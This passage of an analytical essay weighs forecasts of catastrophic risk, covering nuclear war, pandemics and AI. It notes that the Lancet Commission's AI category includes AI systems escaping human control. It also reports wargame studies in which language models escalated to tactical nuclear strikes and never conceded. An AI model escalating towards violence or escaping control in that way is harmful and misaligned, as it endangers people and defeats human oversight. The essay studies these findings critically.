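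The commission's AI category is wider than its name suggests. It includes people using AI to design biological weapons, which Ord would count as an engineered pandemic. The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* show that it also includes AI systems escaping human control with goals of their own. The commission's AI risk and Ord's therefore cover different sets of disasters.

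The commission had no new method for estimating the chance of extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) points out that the commission's figures for AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from specialists, come from the 2022 tournament. They predate the release of ChatGPT and add no new evidence about extinction risk, although newspapers reported the commission's warning as a fresh finding. The commissioners acknowledged a "wide divergence" among forecasters about AI, and CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* notes that the AI estimates are theoretical, since no malicious AI event on a global scale has yet occurred.

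A rough calculation shows how obesity can outrank the threats that could kill everyone. If ten billion people died in 2060, they would lose about 400 billion years of life between then and 2100. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4% gives 1.6 billion years, and multiplying it by the specialists' 3% gives 12 billion, both below the figure for obesity. (The commission's own figure for malicious AI is 10.4 billion.) But the calculation stops in 2100 and leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, which is most of what makes extinction different from other disasters. The commission's separate tier for extinction is a sensible way of handling that, though it means the DALY figures can't determine how much attention nuclear war should get compared with obesity.

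### The Doomsday Clock

In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Midnight stands for a catastrophe that humanity brings on itself. The *Bulletin* introduced the Clock in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, and a board of experts now reviews it each year.

The Clock is best read as the board's opinion on whether leaders are making things better or worse, not as a probability. On that question, the board agrees with RAND and, for nuclear weapons, with Ord. The board doesn't say how likely midnight is, or within what period, so no later event could show that 85 seconds was wrong. The move from 89 seconds in 2025 to 85 in 2026 doesn't correspond to any particular rise in risk either. The setting also reflects slow changes in policy more than immediate danger. It stayed at seven minutes through the Cuban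 Missile Crisis in 1962, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to twelve the following year, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

### Whether the past misleads survivors

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record makes catastrophes seem less likely than they are, because of the survivorship bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for in their estimate of natural extinction risk.

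Imagine a hundred young planets, each with an even chance of a huge asteroid strike. Nine times out of ten, a strike prevents intelligent life from ever evolving. Fifty planets escape, and five of the other fifty recover, so intelligent observers appear on 55. Only five of those 55, or 9%, have a strike in their geological record, although half of all the planets had one. If $p$ is the chance of the strike and $s$ is the chance that observers appear in spite of it, the share of observers who find one in their past is

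$$\frac{ps}{1-p+ps}.$$

When $s$ is close to zero, this share is also close to zero, however large $p$ is. Observers who judged their risk by their own record would then think they were far safer than they actually were.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Judging investment funds only by those still trading is a mistake because some funds were always going to survive, whereas humanity's survival was not guaranteed. Our existence is therefore evidence against the idea that the past was very dangerous.

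The example of the planets shows why it matters whether we take our existence for granted, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that we don't know whether the chance of a strike is 50% or 1%, and we find no strike in our record. The chance that a planet escapes a strike and goes on to have observers is 50% on the first hypothesis and 99% on the second. Our clean record therefore favours the second hypothesis by about two to one, just as it would if there were no selection effect. But if we take our existence for granted, the relevant chance is that of observers having a clean record. That is 91% on the first hypothesis and 99.9% on the second, so our record barely helps us tell them apart.

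Thomas seems to have the better case. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The man couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow can answer that in a large enough universe someone was bound to survive, and that we could only have been among the survivors. Whether that answer works depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

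For most of the catastrophes here the dispute matters little, because the shadow is large only where almost nobody would survive. If a nuclear war had killed a third of humanity, most people alive today would probably still have been born, or would have had counterparts who could study the question. In the formula, with $p$ at 50% and $s$ at 70%, 41% of observers would find such a war in their past, not far below the true rate of 50%. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real, though limited, evidence about how likely one is.

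Near misses add evidence, since people survive them and record them. The Lancet commissioners counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams, or one close call every three years. Estimating the probability of war from this count requires a judgement about how close the calls were. If one in a hundred would normally end in war, the chance of war is about 0.3% a year, or 0.03% if one in a thousand would.

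### The estimates side by side

The table also includes a set of figures from *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer describes them as "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed". They show how far someone who broadly trusts Ord's estimates can still differ from him. The table has no separate entries for RAND and the Doomsday Clock, which give no probabilities, or for the Lancet Commission, whose figures for AI are already in the tournament columns.

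| | Ord, 2020 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament experts, 2022 | *Is it so much to ask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Existential catastrophe | Extinction (5,000 people or fewer left) | Extinction (5,000 people or fewer left) | Existential catastrophe |
| Period | 100 years from 2020 | By 2100 | By 2100 | By 2100 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
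| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.3% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no estimate | no estimate | 0.1% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% | about 52%, if the risks are independent |
| A tenth of humanity killed within five years, all causes | no estimate | 9% | 20% | no estimate |

AI is the largest single danger in every column. The estimates for nuclear war are all below 1% and differ by at most a factor of eight. Both groups in the tournament think a catastrophe that most people survive is several times more likely than extinction. So if something does go badly wrong during the transition, people, and perhaps companies, will probably survive and go on to build advanced AI.

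The highest estimate for AI is more than a hundred times the lowest. This is partly because the definitions differ: permanent human powerlessness, a common fear about AI, counts as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. But definitions can't explain the difference between the tournament's two columns, because everyone in the tournament answered the same question.

People in the industry have recently given public estimates that are higher still than the experts' median. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Anderson observes that this is more than three times what the tournament's experts gave for the rest of the century. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less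 severe than extinction. These people know the systems well, but they also chose to work on AI, some of them because they already thought it dangerous.

### Are Ord's figures too high?

Among the other catastrophes, estimates differ most for engineered pandemics. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 330 times the superforecasters' figure and three times the experts'. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord's number has little evidence behind it. A pathogen would have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated communities and kill nearly all of them. Very few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and those that did would also need skills and equipment that terrorist organisations have struggled to acquire.

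Ord can reply that his figure also covers a pandemic that left survivors but ended civilisation for good. He can also point out that techniques once limited to the best laboratories soon spread to less skilled people, and he expects language models to speed this up. As more people become able to make a pandemic weapon, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. This is good reason to think the risk is growing, but it doesn't show that the risk has reached 1 in 30. Given the experts' estimate of 1% and the large obstacles Thorstad describes, Ord's figure looks more likely to be too high than too low.

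The critics' position on AI is weaker than it was. When *The Precipice* appeared, Ord's colleague William MacAskill put the total existential risk for the century at about 1%, which meant the risk from AI had to be small. Two years later the superforecasters' estimate for AI was also low, at 0.38%. Since then AI has advanced much faster than the superforecasters expected, which makes very powerful systems more likely to arrive this century. This weakens one argument for a low estimate, but it doesn't establish a high one, because it doesn't show that such systems would be hard to control. Ord's 10% is now near the middle of the estimates that informed people give.

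### A better hazard rate for the wait

The precondition argument depends on the chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI. The previous section assumed a value for this hazard, but the tournament also allows an estimate based on at least some forecasting. Assuming independence again, the superforecasters' medians of 9% for all causes and 2% for AI leave about 7% for everything else by 2100. The experts' medians of 20% and 12% leave about 9%. Both results are approximate, because medians don't combine exactly this way, but they are strikingly close given how much the two groups disagreed about AI.

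Over the 78 years from 2022, these figures imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.1%, a fifth of the rate assumed earlier. The chance of such a catastrophe during a 25-year wait for advanced AI would then be between 2% and 3%, instead of 12%. With the invented 80% and 40% chances of handling AI well, this risk would lower the overall chance of handling it well by about one percentage point.

That is probably too low for this purpose, because it counts only disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity. A war that killed 200 million people, or a pandemic several times worse than Covid, would fall well short of that threshold and could still wreck the governments and the trust between countries that a safe transition needs. Smaller disasters are also more common than larger ones. An annual risk between 0.1% and 0.5% is consistent with everything above, and someone who thinks that even a regional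 war between nuclear powers would end cooperation on AI could reasonably go higher.

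## Nuclear war and conflict between great powers

The United States and China lead the development of AI, and both have nuclear weapons. A large nuclear war involving either country would hit the laboratories and governments that have to manage the transition to advanced AI. The two countries' rivalry over AI could help cause such a war.

### How a nuclear war could start

In deliberate escalation, leaders know what is happening and choose to use nuclear weapons anyway. A country losing a conventional war might fire one small nuclear weapon to make its enemy stop. If the enemy fires one back, each further step can seem less bad than giving in.

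Leaders can also miscalculate in a crisis when they see correctly what the other side is doing but misjudge why. For example, one government might move its missile launchers out of their bases so that they could survive an attack. Its rival may think it is preparing to attack and consider striking before the launchers are hidden. Even if neither government wants a war, each has a reason to strike first if it thinks the other is about to.

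A false alarm can lead to war if a country believes it is under attack and fires back. This nearly happened on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. The analyst Erin Dumbacher thinks Soviet leaders would have had grounds to launch if Petrov had judged the alarm real (her *Foreign Affairs* article is summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*). Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts they would have launched on satellite data alone. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders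 were unusually ready to believe an attack was coming.

A nuclear weapon could also explode by accident if a safety device or procedure failed. An accident in peacetime would probably not start a war, but during a crisis a government might mistake it for an attack.

### The arsenals in late 2026

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Khaleej Times' *'85 seconds to midnight'* (2026) cites the Federation of American Scientists' count of about 12,331 warheads, with Russia and the United States holding more than 83% of the world's stockpiles. The total is still falling slowly, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired weapons, while the number available for use is rising. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert, ready for launch at short notice.

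New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's forces. It had lost much of its value before it expired in February 2026, because inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no formal extension followed. Both countries could increase their deployed forces without building anything new, by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. Without inspections, each has to guess whether the other is doing so.

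The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than Russia or the United States has. But if the United States decides that it needs enough weapons to deter both rivals at once, Russia will probably want to match the increase, and a treaty between those two countries couldn't settle the competition because it would leave out China. China has so far refused to join three-way arms control talks, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

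### What forecasters expect

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1% (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). A sample of the American public gave 10%.

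If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the experts' estimate is about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.05%. During a 25-year wait for advanced AI, the chance of such a war would be about 6% at the experts' rate and 1.2% at the superforecasters'. By the experts' estimate, the yearly risk from nuclear war alone is near the middle of the 0.1–0.5% range that seemed plausible for all disabling catastrophes other than AI.

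These estimates are rough. The superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a death toll about eighty times smaller, which should be more likely, and the five-year difference in deadlines is too short to explain this. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None took place, so the experts may have been too worried, or the world may have been lucky.

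Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the forecasts. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double the forecast risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Russia and the United States fight, with 500 deaths | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
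| Russia and another NATO country fight, with 500 deaths | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| India and Pakistan fight, with 500 deaths | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear launch after a false alarm | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

If China invades Taiwan, the experts' estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe rises from 5% to 11.5%. They put the chance of an invasion this decade at 25%, so cases with both an invasion and a nuclear catastrophe account for about 2.9 of the original 5 percentage points. That is more than half of the risk, though the invasion may not cause the catastrophe in all of these cases. The calculation is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly and only 36 experts answered the question about Taiwan.

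The experts also don't think that one nuclear attack would inevitably lead to a full-scale war. By their estimates, a deliberate attack would multiply the chance of 10 million deaths by 4, to about 20%. Roughly 15% of participants thought an accidental explosion would lower the risk by frightening governments into taking more care.

Most participants came from the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, with very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. They answered before New START expired and before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. They cited armed conflict and the decline of arms control as causes of danger, so many of them would probably give higher figures now.

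### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear weapons start fires across a wide area. In a dense city, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a column of hot smoke. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima in 1945, but not in Nagasaki. Some of the smoke is soot, which absorbs sunlight. If the soot gets high enough, the sun heats it and the surrounding air, and the soot rises further, into the stratosphere.

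Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay for years. Winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall and rainfall declines. In the most severe simulations, parts of the northern hemisphere freeze even in summer. Crops fail because of frosts in the growing season, or because the season has become too short for them to ripen. Countries that still have grain would probably stop exporting it, and those that depend on imports would have none left once they had used up their stocks.

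Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) observed part of this process when they tracked smoke from Canadian wildfires. Sunlight heated the soot in the smoke, causing it to rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. The fires were far too small to cool the planet noticeably, but they show that sunlight lifts soot once it is high enough.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined climate models with models of crops and fisheries. The table gives three of their six scenarios. A teragram is a million tonnes.

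| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small weapons, India and Pakistan | 5 teragrams | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 larger weapons, India and Pakistan | 47 teragrams | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 weapons, United States, Russia and their allies | 150 teragrams | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these estimates, famine kills ten to fifteen times as many people as the explosions do. The estimates assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt little, such as by changing crops or eating grain meant for animals. The largest war also uses more warheads than Russia and the United States now have deployed, so the two countries would first have to load some from storage.

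Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 nuclear weapons. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the world hardly cooled. Alan Robock, who also worked on the famine study, and his colleagues objected that Reisner's team had modelled a place like an Atlanta suburb, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city, and had stopped the simulated fire after forty minutes. A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that whether the smoke reaches the stratosphere depends largely on how much fuel is on the ground, with more fuel sending it higher.

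At Congress's request, the US National Academies examined the question in a 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee found large gaps in knowledge at every step, including which targets countries would hit, how modern cities burn, how high the smoke would rise and how societies would respond to a food shortage. It did not endorse any single death toll, and it recommended more research and a systematic comparison of the competing models.

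Xia's highest figure is therefore best read as an estimate for the case where several uncertain steps all go badly. But Reisner's team modelled only a small war, so its result doesn't show that a large one would be mild. Even without soot, a war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions and destroy both governments.

### AI in early warning and decisions

Early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process and verify information as the United States modernises the network that carries warnings and orders. A system that compared satellite images with radar and weather data might have identified the reflection that triggered the false Soviet alarm in 1983. For now, though, the Pentagon mainly wants AI for planning, intelligence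 analysis and office work, and Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat".

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but sees a serious problem in the difference between peacetime and crisis data. An AI system learns what is normal from years without a nuclear attack. In a crisis, armed forces behave in ways that the system has rarely or never encountered, so it may be wrong when leaders most need it.

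Making warning systems more accurate also reduces the risk of accidental war less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and that the warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years. Only about 1% of alarms are then real. If AI cuts false alarms to one every thousand years, half of all alarms are real. If leaders retaliate with a probability equal to their confidence that an alarm is real, the yearly risk of war by false alarm falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. False alarms are a hundred times rarer, but the risk has only halved because leaders trust each alarm more.

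A recent incident shows how people can misplace their trust in AI. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (first reported for CNN by Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it had misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the source, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

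One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war". That is hard to judge, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to fighting, and the Pentagon did not comment. The way the error spread is worrying either way. The standard format made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes experts who say the military has no single standard for checking such material. People caught the mistake only after the operation had begun.

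Writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that even accurate information from AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Their article, *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, starts from "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, participants imagined a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, saving American troops. The share who preferred the strike to continuing the ground war was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million.

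The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, now looked moderate by comparison. Nobody had given the participants false information. If people react this strongly to the list of options, an AI system that prepares options for a president could push the decision towards nuclear use without making any errors.

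However, the experiment involved no AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no responsibility for the result. Slovic and Lin also claim that the speed and volume of AI-generated information would worsen numbing and tunnel vision in a crisis, which is plausible but less well tested. The experiment does suggest a use for AI, since direct comparison sharply reduced support for the deadliest choice. A decision aid that always showed the expected casualties of the non-nuclear alternatives might help leaders consider them.

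The danger that an AI system will launch weapons by itself gets more attention. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Messmer suggests extending that commitment to every nuclear-armed state. Peter W. Singer argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, that the fear of a machine launching weapons distracts from more likely dangers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that politicians and the press were preoccupied with rogue AI while the near miss with the Chinese ship passed almost unnoticed. They have a point on the evidence so far, because people made every decision in that incident.

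A government might still want to automate a launch because this would make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. But a leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine this logic in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, a partial precedent, could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack had destroyed the leadership.

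Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When an automated system controlled the strike, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe the threat, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, but even a modest advantage could tempt a government to build such a system or pretend to have one. Its opponents would then have to plan for a machine that might mistake a military exercise for an intervention.

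### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. Each country chose from actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five models are now long out of date.

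In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports "nuclear signalling", which includes threats, in 95% of games, although its opening gives the same figure for nuclear strikes. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, and GPT-5.2 did so in 79%. GPT-5.2 escalated to all-out nuclear war in 14% of its games, and Claude never did.

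None of the models surrendered or made a real concession. Their threats rarely worked, because the opponent usually escalated in response. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the scenario set a deadline.

Payne ran only 21 games, with each model in 14 of them, so GPT-5.2's 14% comes from two games. No human players faced the same scenarios, so there is no way to know whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. A model in a game also has nothing to lose, and it has learned from many novels and strategy papers in which crises escalate. Newer models may behave differently. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Its most useful result may be the effect of the deadline, because real crises have deadlines too. An AI adviser that seemed cautious in peacetime tests might give very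 different advice to a president with twenty minutes to decide.

### How the race for AI could cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle some settlement should always leave both better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states may fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength, partly because each has a reason to bluff. They may be unable to trust each other's promises when the balance of power is shifting. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* uses these reasons to analyze how a period of very rapid AI improvement would change the risk of war.

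AI could make all of these problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so two rivals may both expect to win. A country about to fall far behind has little reason to believe the leader will still respect its interests in five years. And if superintelligence would bring lasting control of the world, the two sides can't simply share it.

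A rival might also fear that AI will find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving it unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that AI could do this, because countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence had designed them. But fear of losing its deterrent might be enough to make a government fire sooner in a crisis.

AI could also make war less likely, by monitoring arms control agreements or by giving leaders better information. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that even if good and bad effects are equally likely, people should worry. Suppose the yearly risk is as likely to fall to a tenth of its present level as to rise tenfold. The average multiplier is then

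$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 5.05.$$

If the risk starts at the experts' estimate of 0.25% a year, the good outcome lowers it to 0.025% and the bad one raises it to 2.5%. Over five years, the total risk is about 0.1% in the good case and 12% in the bad one. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but a risk that is already low can rise by many more percentage points than it can fall.

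A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might start a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. However, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Evidence of such improvement is becoming easier to find, because AI companies now publicly discuss how much of their research AI does. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between China and the United States.

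Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one country tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and possibly going as far as bombing data centres. Since every country knows this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already roughly the situation, and they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing.

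Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, and a rival may not see it happen. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, particularly if the country has spread its computers over many sites. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this kind of deterrence could work only with a clearer limit, set well before AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

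The critics seem right that MAIM's main weakness is its reliance on a country attacking first, based on an intelligence estimate, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it only to respond to an attack that has already happened. If the estimate understates a rival's progress, the sabotage comes too late, and if it overstates it, one nuclear power may bomb another over a research project that posed no threat. The case of the Chinese ship shows how wrong such an estimate can be. The threat of sabotage could still give governments time to reach an agreement if they could inspect each other's data centres, but countries that trusted each other enough to allow inspections would need the threat less.

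## Pandemics and biological weapons

Unlike a nuclear war, which needs a government to start it, a pandemic can start with an infected animal, a laboratory accident or a small group that wants to do harm. If hundreds of millions of people die, the cause may make little difference to how well society handles advanced AI afterwards, but some causes are much more likely than others, and AI does not affect them all equally.

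### Natural outbreaks

Most pandemics begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person and then spreads among people. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* counts one to five recorded pandemics a century, averaging three. *Post-COVID-19* (2024), which includes only pandemics that killed at least a million people a year, finds one about every 33 years since 1855. Both rates imply roughly a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, so if advanced AI is 25 years away, the chance of at least one more pandemic before it arrives is slightly above 50%.

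A pandemic can kill millions of people without disabling society. Covid killed 25 million or more, yet governments, chip factories and AI laboratories kept working. The 1918 influenza is a better guide to a severe natural pandemic. It killed perhaps 50 million people, and the same share of today's population would be more than 200 million. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) puts the yearly chance of a pandemic that intense at between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period of history. Estimates for anything worse are only opinions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 5% chance, or about 0.06% a year, that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100.

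History is an imperfect guide to future pandemics because medicine and travel have changed. Many victims of the 1918 influenza died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can now treat, but an infected traveller can now reach another continent in a day. *Global health 2050* describes how Madhav and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, using data on how often diseases jump to humans and how they then spread. This makes better use of the evidence than counting past pandemics, though the worst simulated cases still depend on assumptions about pathogens that nobody has seen.

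### Laboratory accidents

Laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a BMJ history that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. The following year anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Neither accident started a pandemic, because health workers contained the smallpox quickly and anthrax rarely spreads between people.

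An accident may have released the influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and it would have mutated if it had been circulating since then. Many scientists therefore suspect that it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial.

A single suspected case doesn't give a reliable rate, and laboratories have reasons not to report their accidents. The risk also depends on how many laboratories handle viruses that could cause a pandemic, and whether they make those viruses spread more easily, as some "gain-of-function" research does. Even the suspicion of an accident can be harmful. Investigators still disagree about whether Covid came from an animal or a laboratory, and the dispute damaged relations between the United States and China, the two countries that most need to cooperate on AI.

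### Deliberate release

Terrorists have rarely tried biological weapons, and with little success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, killed nobody with either, and turned to nerve gas. Anthrax sent through the American post in 2001 killed five people. Governments have been much more capable. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The treaty has no system of inspections.

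As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever caused a pandemic on purpose, so researchers have no past cases from which to calculate a rate. That history is weak evidence about the next 25 years, because the tools of biology are improving quickly and reaching more people. Attempts also happen in secret, so researchers can't count near misses as they can with nuclear weapons.

An engineered pandemic could be worse than a natural one. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and a virus that kills its hosts quickly may spread less, but a person designing a weapon could try to make a pathogen both contagious and lethal, or able to evade the immunity people already have. The respondents in 2008 gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. Their estimates imply that an engineered pandemic that killed more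 than a billion people would have about a one in five chance of killing everyone, compared with one in a hundred for a natural pandemic.

Killing everyone would still be very hard, for reasons beyond the remote islands and scarce expertise that David Thorstad emphasises. An epidemic runs out of people to infect before it has reached them all. In the simplest textbook model, the share $s$ of people who never catch the disease satisfies

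$$s = e^{-R_0(1-s)},$$

where $R_0$ is the average number of people whom one case infects at the start. If $R_0$ is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or nearly half a billion worldwide. A more contagious disease would leave fewer, but the model assumes that everyone mixes freely and nobody reacts. Real people stay at home and close borders, and some have bodies that resist the infection.

This is a reason to doubt high estimates of extinction risk, including Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, though his figure also includes permanent collapse. It is much less reassuring for the transition to advanced AI, because a disease far less deadly than one that causes extinction could derail it.

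### Mirror life

Isolation might not protect people from mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

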